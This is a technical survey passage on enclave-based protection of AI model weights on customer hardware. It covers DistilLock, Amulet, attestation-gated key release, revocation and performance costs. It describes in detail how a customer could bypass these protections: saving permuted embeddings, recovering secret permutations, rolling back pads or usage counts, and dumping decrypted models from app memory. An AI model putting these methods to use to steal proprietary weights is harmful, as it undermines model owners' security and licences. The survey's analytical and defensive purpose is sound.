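DistilLock's equations also suggest a simpler attack, which Mohanty and colleagues do not discuss. The enclave removes the pad before it returns the embeddings xπ, and the GPU needs them in readable form to run the first block. The threat model lets the device owner read everything outside the enclave, so an authorised customer can read and save these embeddings.

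A given token's embedding is the same every time, apart from rounding, because the pad is gone, π is fixed, and Llama and Qwen models add information about the token's position later, inside the attention component. In the small example, "cup" always leaves the enclave as (3, 1, 2). The customer can record that vector and reuse it whenever "cup" appears, without calling the enclave.

The customer could collect the whole embedding table by sending every token in the vocabulary through the enclave once. For Llama 3.1 8B, 63 texts of 2,048 tokens would be enough, and the saved table would take up about 1 GB. Even ordinary training would reveal much of the table, because the enclave returns an embedding for every token in the customer's data. A query limit strict enough to prevent this would also prevent useful training.

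With the saved table and a copy of the obfuscated teacher, the customer can produce correct logits on any machine. The process is short:

1. Look up each token in the saved table to get xπ.
2. Run the obfuscated blocks on a GPU.
3. Apply the obfuscated output layer to get the normal logits.

The saved table was the only missing part, so the customer now has a complete working model. Its internal numbers are in an unusual order, but the customer can use it without knowing either permutation or recovering the original weights.

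A customer who wants the original weights can also use the saved embeddings to recover them. The table on the GPU has its rows in a secret order but its columns in the true order. The customer can look for a stored row that contains the same numbers as the saved (3, 1, 2). Only (1, 2, 3) does, so π must put the columns in the order third, first, second. Real rows have thousands of numbers, some of them equal, so the customer might need several tokens to determine every position. The customer could then reverse π to restore the weights in every block.

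The sparse pad is also weaker than a true one-time pad. A customer knows which tokens go into the enclave and can send the same one repeatedly. That token's position in h′ is non-zero every time, while each other position is non-zero only about 6% of the time if the pad has 7,500 ones. After five repetitions, usually only one candidate would be left, so the customer would know which row of the stored table belongs to that token. Using many more ones would make this attack slower but would save less computation.

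For some models, this attack doesn't require a working enclave. Many small language models, including Llama 3.2 3B, save memory by using the same weights for the embedding table and the output layer, so W_cls is the transpose of W_emb. The GPU's copy of the output layer, πᵀW_cls, is then the transpose of W_embπ, the table that the customer would otherwise have to collect. Anyone who copied the files could read that table directly. To prevent this, the owner would have to disguise the output layer further or train separate weights for it.

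Li and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in CoreGuard, which uses a pad to stop the device owner from comparing the enclave's input with its output. DistilLock uses its pad in a similar way, but its input is a token from a known list, so the device owner can record every possible output. CoreGuard authorises values from the middle of the model. These depend on all the text so far, and there are far too many possible values to record.

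Moving DistilLock's authorisation to the middle would therefore stop a customer from building such a table, but it would leave the first half of the teacher unprotected and wouldn't stop the other attacks on permuted weights.

### Who counts as unauthorised?

In the lockdown experiment, an unauthorised user is someone whose input has not gone through the two permutations. This describes a thief who copies the files from a disk and has never had access to a working enclave for them. DistilLock works as intended against this thief if the embedding table and output layer are separate and the thief does not try to work out the permutations.

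The term doesn't cover a customer who was once authorised and saved the embeddings. That customer could keep using the teacher after the agreed training run, or pass the table and the obfuscated files to someone else, who also wouldn't need an enclave. It also doesn't cover a customer who uses correctly authorised logits to train a second student. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude distillation by authorised users from CoreGuard's aims, while Mohanty and colleagues present preventing unauthorised distillation as DistilLock's main purpose.

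Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They have built the system only on Intel SGX and tested only standard distillation, leaving more advanced forms as an open question. The pad and permutations add steps, and future attacks, for instance through side channels or better surrogate training, may weaken the system's guarantees.

In one of those forms, on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores it, so the student learns from its own mistakes. DistilLock should support this, since the teacher would still only score finished text. But every training step would produce new text, so the enclave would have to authorise new inputs throughout the run, and the owner couldn't prepare a fixed set of logits in advance.

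### Later designs

So far, no later published system seems to use an enclave to protect a teacher on the customer's device, as DistilLock does. The closest later work protects something smaller or has a different aim. In *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, for example, the adapters run in enclaves, but they help answer requests rather than train a student.

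*VeilTune* (2026) concerns a provider who wants to fine-tune a private adapter on a customer's data without revealing the adapter. It criticizes earlier methods for giving the customer intermediate values or predictions that the customer can use to copy the adapter. DistilLock has a similar weakness because it gives the customer both the permuted embeddings and the teacher's logits.

In *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also consider proprietary teachers on customers' hardware, but they try to trace leaks instead of preventing them. They criticise an earlier hardware lock on a model's inputs because it gives no protection once an authorised user has unlocked the model. DistilLock also locks the inputs, so the same objection applies to it.

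The method relies on a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output identifies a particular chip because it depends on tiny manufacturing differences. The device uses this output to make small changes to the teacher's logits, and a student trained on those logits learns the resulting pattern. To trace a suspicious student, the owner recovers the pattern from the student's outputs and compares it with a private list of registered devices.

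Lyu and colleagues built the identifying circuit on a programmable chip and tested the method on image classifiers and encoders, which turn an input into a list of numbers that other programs can use. The pattern survived ordinary fine-tuning. Long retraining or added noise could weaken it, but the retraining took considerable effort and the noise noticeably reduced the student's accuracy.

Heat, voltage changes and ageing can alter between 1% and 5% of the circuits' bits. Some bits are also predictable, so a 10-bit identifier might distinguish only about 256 devices instead of 1,024. An owner with many customers would need a longer identifier.

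This method would need changes to work with DistilLock, because DistilLock's GPU produces the final logits outside the enclave, where the customer could read them before the enclave added a fingerprint. The model owner would have to build the fingerprint into the weights of each customer's copy of the teacher or send the logits back through the enclave. But a customer who had saved the permuted embeddings could run the blocks without the enclave, and the outputs would then carry the fingerprint only if it was built into the weights.

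## How is the model unlocked on a device, and can access be withdrawn?

Every design described so far depends on a secret inside the enclave. For a fully shielded model, the secret is the key that decrypts the weights. For DistilLock, it is two permutations and a supply of prepared pads. The model owner can't build the secret into the enclave's program, because the customer receives that program as an ordinary file and could extract the secret from it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) therefore recommends a general-purpose program that contains no secrets. The owner sends the secret over the network after the enclave has proved which code it is running.

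This is usually called attestation-gated key release. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document from the body that develops internet standards, lists protecting a model from the device's own buyer among the uses of attestation. The manufacturer can send the whole model after the device passes the check, or install an encrypted copy beforehand and then send only the key. For a model of several gigabytes, sending the key is much more practical because a key is a few dozen bytes long.

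### From encrypted file to running model

The steps below combine Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design with the random challenge that Birkholz and colleagues describe:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer, who can keep them on an ordinary disk.
2. The customer's machine starts the enclave, and the hardware measures the enclave's program.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and contacts the owner's key service.
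4. The key service replies with a random number that it has never used before.
5. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement, the random number and the enclave's public key.
6. The key service checks the signature and looks for the measurement in its list of approved programs.
7. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
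8. The enclave recovers the key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

Ordinary software on the customer's machine carries these messages, but it can't read the key.

The same exchange could deliver DistilLock's permutations. Also encrypting the obfuscated weights on disk would do little to hide them from the device owner, who can read them on the GPU anyway.

The key service becomes a target. A cloud provider's built-in service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. An owner who runs the service on its own machine avoids that risk but must build it securely and check the proofs correctly.

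A third option is to create the key inside the enclave and never let it out. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND requires this for models that need its two highest security levels. Because the model's owner would never hold the key, they couldn't withdraw access by refusing to send it. Withdrawal would depend entirely on the enclave's program.

### What the proof covers

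A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program. Changing even one character of the program produces a different hash, so a customer who adds a line that saves the weights to disk will not get the key.

The hash covers only what the hardware measures, usually what is present at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem on servers where one enclave encloses a whole virtual machine. Programs that start later don't appear in the measurement, so two different programs on the same machine would present the same proof. A key service that checked only this proof could give the model's key to the wrong program. The company solves this by adding the particular program's identity to the signed document. A program with the right code but different start-up settings also gets no key.

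An approved program may still be unsafe. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, an executive at the confidential computing company OPAQUE, gives the example of an approved program with a function that exports the weights. Attestation does not remove that function, so someone has to read the code before approving the program.

The customer needs to read the program's source code too, since the program handles the customer's private data and communicates with the model owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening the source code to everyone involved. But whoever compiles the program could add something that isn't in the source. A reproducible build makes such additions detectable, because anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. The customer and the model owner can each build the program and compare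 the results before the owner approves its measurement.

### Tying the key to one enclave

Without the random number in step 4, a customer could record a valid proof, tamper with the machine and present the old proof later. A signature over the number shows that the hardware signed the document after the key service chose that number. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state could still change immediately afterwards, so the owner has to decide how recent a proof must be.

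The temporary public key prevents a malicious program from using a genuine enclave's proof to obtain the model's key. A customer could run such a program alongside a genuine enclave. The program would request the model's key and pass the key service's request for proof to the enclave, which would produce a valid one. The key service would accept the proof but encrypt its reply with the public key contained in it. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so the malicious program couldn't read the reply.

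This ties the released key to one running enclave. When the enclave shuts down, its private key disappears, so the enclave has to repeat the exchange the next time it starts. To allow offline starts, the enclave can instead seal the weights' key by encrypting it with a second key and storing it on the disk. The processor derives this second key from its own secret and the enclave's identity, so another machine can't decrypt a copy of the sealed file.

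An owner who sells a licence for one device also has to recognise that device. Some forms of attestation hide the device's identity for privacy and prove only that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices. With these, the owner would need another way to count devices, such as registering each one during installation.

### Withdrawing access

An owner can stop further use in several ways, each with its own requirement.

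| Method | What stops | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new keys | The enclave's next start | A program that doesn't store the key |
| Expiry date | Use after that date | A clock the customer can't change |
| Usage limit | Use after a set number of inputs | A counter the customer can't reset |
| Online renewal | Use after a missed renewal | A regular connection and a reliable timer |

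Refusing new keys has no effect on an enclave that is already running. A customer who learns that the licence is about to end could leave the machine on for months.

An expiry date is hard to enforce because many enclaves have no clock of their own, according to Birkholz and colleagues. These enclaves have to get the time from the operating system, and the device owner can set that clock back. Online renewal lets the model owner decide from a server whether access continues, but the enclave still has to detect when a renewal is overdue. The device owner can delay messages or disconnect the machine, so the program has to stop if no renewal arrives.

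Frequent renewal also makes the model less reliable for honest customers. A hospital's model would stop whenever the connection or the owner's server was down for longer than the renewal period. One reason to put a model on a device is to let it work offline, but an owner who allows a month offline has to accept that withdrawing access may take a month.

To cut off access, an enclave has to erase the decrypted weights as well as the key, because it can keep running the model while those weights are in its memory. A DistilLock enclave would have to erase its secret permutations and pads. The obfuscated weights would stay on the GPU, but the customer could no longer get new inputs authorised.

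### Going back to an earlier version

In a rollback attack, the customer restores an older version of the software or its saved data. Suppose version 1 of the enclave's program has a flaw that leaks the weights, and version 2 fixes it. The model owner removes version 1 from the approved list, and the key service stops sending it keys. But if version 1 has already sealed a key on the disk, the customer can disconnect the machine and start the old program. To force updates, the model owner therefore has to require a new key at every start.

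A user may be able to get around a usage limit by restoring an earlier copy of the machine. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an individual proposal rather than an agreed standard, gives the example of a business partner allowed 100 answers with detailed probabilities. If ordinary software keeps the count, the partner can restore a copy from when the count was 20 and collect another 80 answers. The count therefore has to be stored where restoring the machine doesn't change it. The program also has to reserve each answer before releasing it, because otherwise two requests that arrive together could both use the last one.

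In designs with one-time pads, a rollback could reveal the secret permutation. In the earlier example, the enclave returned (5, 8, 3) for the input (1, 2, 3) and the pad (7, 1, 2). If the customer restores the list of unused pads and sends (4, 2, 9), the enclave adds the same pad and returns (11, 11, 3).

The customer subtracts the first result from the second, which cancels out the pad and leaves (6, 3, 0). The two inputs differ by (3, 0, 6), so the secret order must be third, first, second. An enclave that prepares pads in advance and stores them on disk therefore needs a reliable record of which ones it has used.

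Keeping the count only in the enclave's memory would avoid most of these problems, because there would be no saved count to restore. At each start, the key service would grant an allowance of, say, 10,000 inputs, and the enclave would stop when the allowance ran out. The customer would need a connection at every start and might lose the unused part of the allowance after a power cut.

DistilLock could limit inputs in this way, but not logits. Das's design holds each answer inside a protected area until a final check allows its release, which works only if the answer cannot leave any other way. In DistilLock, the GPU produces the logits outside the enclave, so they cannot be held there for a final check.

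### What the owner can't take back

Withdrawing access affects only future use of the enclave. The customer keeps any logits saved during training and the student model, which runs without an enclave. Das explicitly excludes training on answers that a customer was entitled to receive.

A DistilLock customer who has saved the permuted embeddings can also keep using the teacher model, even if the owner refuses every later request. With a partitioned model, the customer keeps a copy of every layer that ran on the GPU.

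Withdrawing access is much more useful when a customer needs the protected model every day than when the customer needs it only for one training run of a student model. A licence that expires after the student is trained has little effect on the customer, who can no longer send new texts through the enclave to train another student but can still train one on the saved logits.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

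OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for these arrangements, in September 2026, and it is still a developer preview. The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and contains the policy for unlocking them. It lists the measurements of approved programs and the proof required from the hardware, which may include separate attestation from a GPU. The company that built the model and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign the manifest. An optional link to another signing system shows who published the weights.

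Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that during the exchange described above, the key service also checks whether the hardware's certificates have been revoked. The service records which manifest it will accept before any request arrives. Otherwise, a customer could write a more permissive manifest and submit it with their own valid signatures.

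After release, the enclave has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop answering and erase its key. Siddique acknowledges in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation that this needs a suitable time source, and that changing a status in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has been erased from memory.

The public demonstration tests only how the service decides whether to release a key. The service releases a placeholder key when it receives an approved measurement and refuses when it receives one that isn't approved. The whole demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process with made-up hardware evidence. It loads no model and uses no enclave, so it provides no evidence that the weights would stay secret on a real machine.

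All 91 tests in the accompanying suite pass, but the suite also uses artificial hardware certificates and omits the cryptographic checks for GPUs. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has carried out the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. Those runs are stronger evidence than the demonstration, but the company itself reported them, and they used data-centre hardware rather than customers' laptops or phones. Even with real chips, a key service can't distinguish a valid signature made by the hardware from one made by someone who has extracted its signing key.

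### What companies use in practice

Many models already on phones have had much weaker protection. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone could copy them from the app's files.

Encryption often gave little protection. Sun and colleagues ran some of the apps that encrypted their models on their own phones and used a common testing tool to search the memory for the decrypted model. They got the model-running feature to work in 29 apps and extracted models from 18 of them (62%, though the paper gives 66%). Because developers often buy the same models from a few suppliers, the 18 extractions affected 347 apps.

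Most of the extracted models were easy to find. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, and the tool usually copied the decrypted model from memory just before the app freed that memory. One developer had encrypted both the model and the code that ran it, but Sun and colleagues found the model by copying a larger part of the app's memory. An enclave is designed to prevent this kind of copying.

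Licence checks had a similar weakness. Some suppliers' software checked a licence file before decrypting the model, but app developers shipped that file unprotected, so someone could copy it from a paying customer's app and use it to run the supplier's software. Attestation would make this harder because the key service would check the program instead of accepting any copy of a file.

These models were small, at most about 20 MB, and performed tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards. The study is from 2020 and covers only Android, so its percentages don't describe current apps. But when an app or web page decrypts a model in ordinary memory, the device owner can still read it there.

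Commercial products with attested key release are mainly for servers. Confidential AI includes attested key release in its software for managing groups of confidential virtual machines, and says it can be used to license a model to run on a customer's infrastructure. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* (2026) reports that Corvex launched a similar product in March 2026. Corvex's product uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to keep weights from the company that operates the machines.

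| System | Stage | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential AI's key release | Commercial | Servers with confidential virtual machines |
| Corvex Secure Model Weights | Commercial | Servers with confidential GPUs |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | Servers in OPAQUE's own tests |
| *ASGARD*, *TZ-LLM*, *FlexServe* | Research prototypes | Development boards with an NPU |
| DistilLock | Research prototype | SGX processor and data-centre GPU |

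A hospital with a suitable server can already buy software that unlocks a protected model after attestation. A model owner whose customers have ordinary laptops or phones would have to turn a research prototype into a product and build the key service and renewal system that the prototype lacks.

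## How much speed does the protection cost?

Obfuscation lets an ordinary GPU do most of a model's arithmetic, but the protected model is still slower than an unprotected one. The enclave does its share of the arithmetic on a slower processor. Data has to move between the enclave and the GPU, and one often waits for the other. Preparing fresh secrets, such as one-time pads, also takes time. The disguised model may need more memory or more GPU work. Papers often report only the share of operations that the enclave performs, which designers can calculate without timing anything.

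### What DistilLock counts

Mohanty and colleagues calculated this share for DistilLock and three other designs.

| Design | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| DistilLock | 0.44% | 1.11% |
| Serdab | 3.57% | 4.64% |
| DarkneTZ | 3.58% | 3.55% |
| ShadowNet | 12.34% | 16.40% |

They don't compare DistilLock's running time with an unprotected model's, and report only the total GPU time for their experiments: about 70 hours for distillation and 80 for the simulated thefts. A small share can still matter because the enclave is slow. If a share f of the operations runs s times slower than on the GPU, and the GPU waits for it, the running time grows by a factor of

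(1 − f) + sf

Mohanty and colleagues put the slowdown factor s at about 50. DistilLock would then take 1.22 times as long as the unprotected Llama model and 1.54 times as long as the unprotected Qwen model, before any transfers. ShadowNet would take 7.0 and 9.0 times as long. A value of 50 may be too high for current processors. *SpliTEE* measured a factor of 14 for a 3-billion-weight Llama model in an Intel TDX enclave. At that value, DistilLock's figures would fall to 1.06 and 1.14.

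Oddly, DistilLock's enclave does more work for the smaller model: 62 billion operations for Qwen and 53 billion for Llama. The paper doesn't explain how it counted them, but both totals exactly match

2,048 × (200 × vocabulary size + d)

This appears to be the count for a text of 2,048 tokens, at 200 operations per token for each vocabulary entry. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, compared with Llama's 128,000. If the formula is right, the enclave's work hardly depends on the size of the teacher model. The enclave's share of the computation would then be below 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same vocabulary as the 3B model.

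The paper's count leaves out preparing the pads. A pad for Llama 3.2 3B contains at least 7,558 ones, so calculating its effect requires adding at least that many rows of 3,072 numbers. That is 23 million additions per token, or 48 billion for 2,048 tokens, nearly as many as all the operations the paper counts. If the enclave prepared its own pads, its share would rise from 0.44% to about 0.84%, and the factor of 1.22 would become 1.41. The model owner could prepare the pads on a server instead, but the customer would have to download about 6 KB for every token of training text.

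### Work that an operation count misses

Zhou and colleagues timed the building blocks of obfuscation on one layer of BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million weights. The layer multiplies a 768 × 768 input by a 768 × 768 weight matrix. This takes 453 million multiplications, which the GPU finished in about 0.23 milliseconds.

| Disguise | Enclave's multiplications or divisions | Time to undo it |
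|---|---|---|
| Column scaling | 590,000 | 0.87 ms |
| Low-rank mask, r = 1 | 1.2 million | 3.05 ms |
| Permutation | none | 4.12 ms |

Undoing the permutation took 18 times as long as the GPU's multiplication, although it involves no arithmetic. The enclave has to move 590,000 numbers to new positions in memory, and an operation count leaves out that work. DistilLock's enclave also shuffles large amounts of data, so an estimate of its running time based on its operation count could be much too low.

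Zhou and colleagues also timed a whole BERT block under ArrowCloak, the scheme that combines a low-rank mask, scaling and a permutation.

| Step | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| GPU arithmetic | 6 ms | 0.7% |
| Applying the disguise | 67 ms | 7.2% |
| Transfers between enclave and GPU | 390 ms | 42.2% |
| Recovering the results in the enclave | 461 ms | 49.9% |
| Total | 923 ms | |

At this rate, BERT's 12 blocks would take about 11 seconds, with GPU computation accounting for less than 1% of that. Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger scheme that mixes columns together, which took 903 milliseconds per block. Applying its disguise took longer, but the added time was smaller than the differences between the two schemes in transfer and recovery time.

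These times come from a research prototype in which the enclave ran a Python program and exchanged data with the GPU's program through sockets, a general-purpose way for programs to send each other messages. If each number takes four bytes, the two matrix multiplications in the feed-forward half of the block move about 24 MB in and out of the enclave. The transfers took 139 milliseconds, at roughly 170 MB per second. A common connection between a processor and a graphics card can carry about 16 GB per second, so a well-built product could probably avoid most of the transfer time, but the enclave would still have to recover the results.

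*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) reports an overhead of 19.6% in a controlled test that sent random data between two GPUs on one machine. In a more realistic prototype, Python, sockets and data transfer caused most of the overhead. Both tests used a GPU as the trusted side, so the results don't include the delay a slow enclave processor would add.

Better software may not recover all of the lost speed. Wang and colleagues found their design, ArrowCloak, 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in an SGX enclave. They reported that obfuscation added 46% to the design's running time. If both figures refer to the same tests, dividing the model without obfuscation would have been only about four times as fast as running it all in the enclave. *SpliTEE*, which protects users' prompts instead of weights, also lost most of its speed by dividing the model. Its divided model took 8.4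 times as long as the GPU alone, and the masks were responsible for only 8% to 9% of extra time.

Schemes that change the disguise during use also have to rewrite the weights. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, every complete change means processing 16 GB in the enclave and sending it to the GPU. An owner can make these changes less often or while the device is idle.

### Counting the crossings

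A design avoids much of this slowdown if it uses the enclave less often. TransLinkGuard, by Li and colleagues, authorises the data in every block, so data must cross between the enclave and the rest of the device more times in a deeper model. In DistilLock and Amulet, the number of crossings doesn't depend on the model's depth.

DistilLock and Amulet each need four transfers into or out of the enclave, although DistilLock's paper describes one authorisation per pass and Amulet's describes two interactions. With Amulet, the input enters the enclave and comes out disguised, then the GPU's disguised result enters and the answer comes out. DistilLock makes all four transfers before the first block, so it doesn't have to send the teacher's output back to the enclave.

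The amount of data transferred also affects speed. For Llama 3.2 3B, DistilLock would send the GPU a list of about 7,558 positions for each token, or 30 KB at four bytes per position. The GPU's reply and the permuted embedding would add 6 KB each, so a text of 2,048 tokens would require about 87 MB of transfers. These would take around 5 milliseconds at 16 GB per second, but half a second at the speed of Zhou and colleagues' sockets. A GPU performing 20 trillion operations per second would need about 0.6 seconds to run the teacher on that text, so a slow connection could nearly double the total time.

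### How Amulet keeps the work on the GPU

*Amulet* disguises the data as well as the weights. It multiplies the input X by a secret matrix on each side, and does the same to the weights of each layer:

X̃ = P X Q₀ and W̃₁ = Q₀⁻¹ W₁ Q₁

The GPU multiplies these to get P(XW₁)Q₁. Q₀ and its inverse cancel, leaving the correct result, XW₁, still disguised by P and Q₁. The next layer's weights start with Q₁⁻¹, which cancels Q₁, so the GPU can continue to the last layer without the enclave.

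Unlike permutations, these matrices mix the numbers together. In the earlier example, x = (1, 2), W has the rows (1, 4) and (2, 0), and xW = (5, 4). Suppose we leave out P and give Q₀ the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) and Q₁ the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The GPU then receives the input (4, 3) and weights with the rows (3, 4) and (−1, −4). It computes (9, 4), which is (5, 4) multiplied by Q₁.

Functions such as ReLU have to act on each number separately, so they give wrong results on a mixture. Amulet uses a matrix operation called a Kronecker product to turn the mixture into shuffled multiples of the true numbers. If the multipliers are 2 and 5, then 6 becomes 12 and 30, while −3 becomes −6 and −15. The GPU applies ReLU to get 12, 30, 0 and 0, then converts the result back into a mixture. This works because positive multipliers don't change which numbers ReLU sets to zero. It doesn't work for GELU,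 a smoother function used in BERT and GPT-2, so there Amulet sets one multiplier to 1 and keeps only that copy.

Most of the extra GPU work comes from these conversions. Each ReLU step adds four matrix multiplications and two Kronecker operations, while the disguised linear layers add none. On a laptop with an SGX processor and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super, the protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones on the same GPU. GPT-2 took about 2.9 times as long at every size.

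The measured times exclude preparing fresh pads, which takes about 0.7 seconds per pass for BERT and the smallest GPT-2. An enclave can do this while the device is idle. Reusing pads would save time but create the kind of weakness that Saini and colleagues exploit. In the tests, GPT-2 classified film reviews, which takes one pass per review. Writing an answer takes one pass per token, so if every pass needed new pads, a 100-token answer would require more than a minute of preparation.

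Disguising a model with Amulet also increases its memory use. ResNet-152, an image classifier, grew from 223 MB to 677 MB. That is manageable for a small classifier, but a similar threefold increase would make many language models too large for a laptop's GPU.

Amulet would need changes before it could be used for a teacher model. It returns only a label, while a student model needs logits. To limit rounding errors in large models, it also adds a normalisation step after the last layer. This step keeps the ranking of the answers but changes their probabilities, which the student is supposed to learn.

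### Less work at each crossing

A designer can also keep the crossings but give the enclave less work at each one. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) does this for convolutional image classifiers with a scheme called ConvShatter, which subtracts a secret combination of random kernels from every real kernel in a layer. The GPU receives the altered kernels, the random ones and some decoys, all in a secret order.

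Suppose a real kernel is (4, 5, 6), the random kernel is (1, 0, 3) and the secret coefficient is 2. The altered kernel is then (2, 5, 0). For the input (1, 2, 3), the GPU returns 12 for the altered kernel and 10 for the random one, and the enclave recovers the real kernel's output by computing 12 + 2 × 10 = 32. The enclave also removes a one-time pad from the result and restores the original order.

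All the kernels in a layer share the same combination, so the enclave has to compute it only once per layer. But this weakens the disguise, because subtracting one altered kernel from another cancels the combination and leaves the exact difference between the two real kernels, with only the order of their channels hidden.

With ConvShatter, AlexNet processed 5,860 CIFAR-10 images per second (73.5% of the baseline speed) and 5,543 CIFAR-100 images per second (69.0%). GroupCover, which mixes groups of kernels and gives the enclave more arithmetic to do, reached 57% and 55%. The baseline is a "TEE-GPU" pipeline that apparently divides the work the same way but without obfuscation, so the slowdown compared with an unprotected GPU could be much larger. The ConvShatter paper doesn't name the hardware. It looks like an unfinished draft, because its abstract states a 16% reduction in overhead followed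 by a note to replace this with the actual value.

### Compressing the model to fit the enclave

*TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the GPU by compressing a whole vision model until it fits in TrustZone. It replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones and stores most of the numbers in four bits each. Layers that affect accuracy more get wider matrices. The enclave's program also uses processor instructions that multiply four numbers at once.

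Researchers reduced the DeiT-Small image model from 83 MB to 3.5 MB on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for robots and other devices. The reduced model classified a CIFAR-10 picture in 1,083 milliseconds inside the enclave, compared with 1,022 milliseconds for the original on the GPU. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.5%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes instead of 10, a slightly larger version lost more than three percentage points of accuracy.

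The GPU result is suspiciously slow. With the faster instructions but no compression, one processor core in the enclave ran the same model in 1.80 seconds, so the GPU was less than twice as fast as a single core. A well-tuned GPU program would probably beat *TEE-X* by much more. The times for running the original model in the enclave without *TEE-X* are also inconsistent, at 4.43 seconds in one table and 3.13 in another.

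*TEE-X* was still faster than the two kinds of divided design that Wilson and colleagues tested, which took 1,464 and 1,792 milliseconds. Compression might therefore suit a small image model better than obfuscation. Compressing a large teacher would be much harder. Even if an 8-billion-weight model still worked after the same 23-fold reduction from 32-bit numbers, it would take up 1.4 GB, far more than TrustZone usually provides.

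### Which results can be compared?

The table lists what each study measured. A factor above 1 means the protected model took longer than the baseline, except where the table says "as fast".

| Design or study | Hardware | Model | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilLock | None timed | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Total operations | 0.44% and 1.11% in the enclave |
| Amulet | Laptop with SGX and RTX 2070 Super | 12 models, from AlexNet to GPT-2 XL | Unprotected GPU | 2.8 to 4.8 |
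| *SpliTEE* | TDX enclave and GPU | Llama with 3 billion weights | Unprotected GPU | 8.4 |
| *TEE-X* | Jetson AGX Xavier | DeiT-Small | Unprotected GPU with the original model | 1.06 |
| *MirageNet* | Not stated | AlexNet | Enclave and GPU, apparently without obfuscation | 1.36 to 1.45 |
| GELO | Two GPUs | Random data | Offloading without obfuscation | 1.20 |
| ArrowCloak, Wang and colleagues | SGX machine | Transformers | Whole model in the enclave | 2.83 times as fast |
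| ArrowCloak, Zhou and colleagues | SGX program and GPU | One BERT block | None | 923 ms |

*MirageNet*'s baseline already includes the crossings, so its result doesn't show that MirageNet is faster than Amulet. ArrowCloak's 2.83 is a speed-up over a slow baseline, so it doesn't directly measure the slowdown compared with a GPU. Amulet was 8 to 9 times as fast as full shielding, but that comparison covers only image classifiers because the transformers didn't fit in the enclave. DistilLock's percentages aren't running times, so they can't be ranked against the other results.

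Amulet's result is the most useful for judging how much obfuscation slows a model on a customer's machine, because it was measured on an ordinary laptop and compared with an unprotected GPU. Systems that protect the accelerator itself, such as TZ-LLM, slow text generation much less, but they need hardware that supports this.

### Energy, long texts and full training runs

The papers on DistilLock, Amulet, *MirageNet* and *TEE-X* report no energy measurements. On a phone or laptop, energy use could matter as much as speed. Preparing pads and running Amulet's extra matrix multiplications use power even when they don't delay an answer.

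Long texts require large transfers in designs that compute softmax in the enclave, because the enclave needs a score for every pair of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 attention heads per block, a text of 8,192 tokens produces about 2.1 billion scores per block. At two bytes per score, 4.3 GB enters the enclave and 4.3 GB leaves it for each of the model's 32 blocks. DistilLock and Amulet avoid these transfers by computing softmax on the GPU. DistilLock's relative overhead might fall as texts get longer, because the GPU's attention work grows faster than the enclave's work, but Mohanty and colleagues didn't test this.

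They also didn't time a full distillation run on a consumer device. The enclave slows only the teacher's part of each training step, and it could prepare the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. A full run might therefore slow down by less than the factors calculated above.

Memory may be a greater obstacle than speed. An 8-billion-weight teacher takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight. A student with 1.2 billion weights needs about 10 GB more for its weights, gradients and the two running averages that the Adam training method keeps for each weight. That makes 26 GB before activations or logits. The A100 in the experiments had 40 GB, while Amulet's test laptop had 8 GB of graphics memory. A customer with a similar laptop would need a smaller or more heavily compressed teacher, even if the enclave added no delay.

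## Can the original weights be recovered from the obfuscated ones?

Research published in 2025 and 2026 shows that the weights on the GPU are often still useful without the enclave, even though model owners accept this loss of speed to prevent that. Each of the attacks below works even if the enclave itself is secure, because it exploits a property of the weights or masks that the disguise leaves unchanged.

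### Directions that survive fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. The cosine of the angle between two columns measures how closely their directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles, whatever their lengths.

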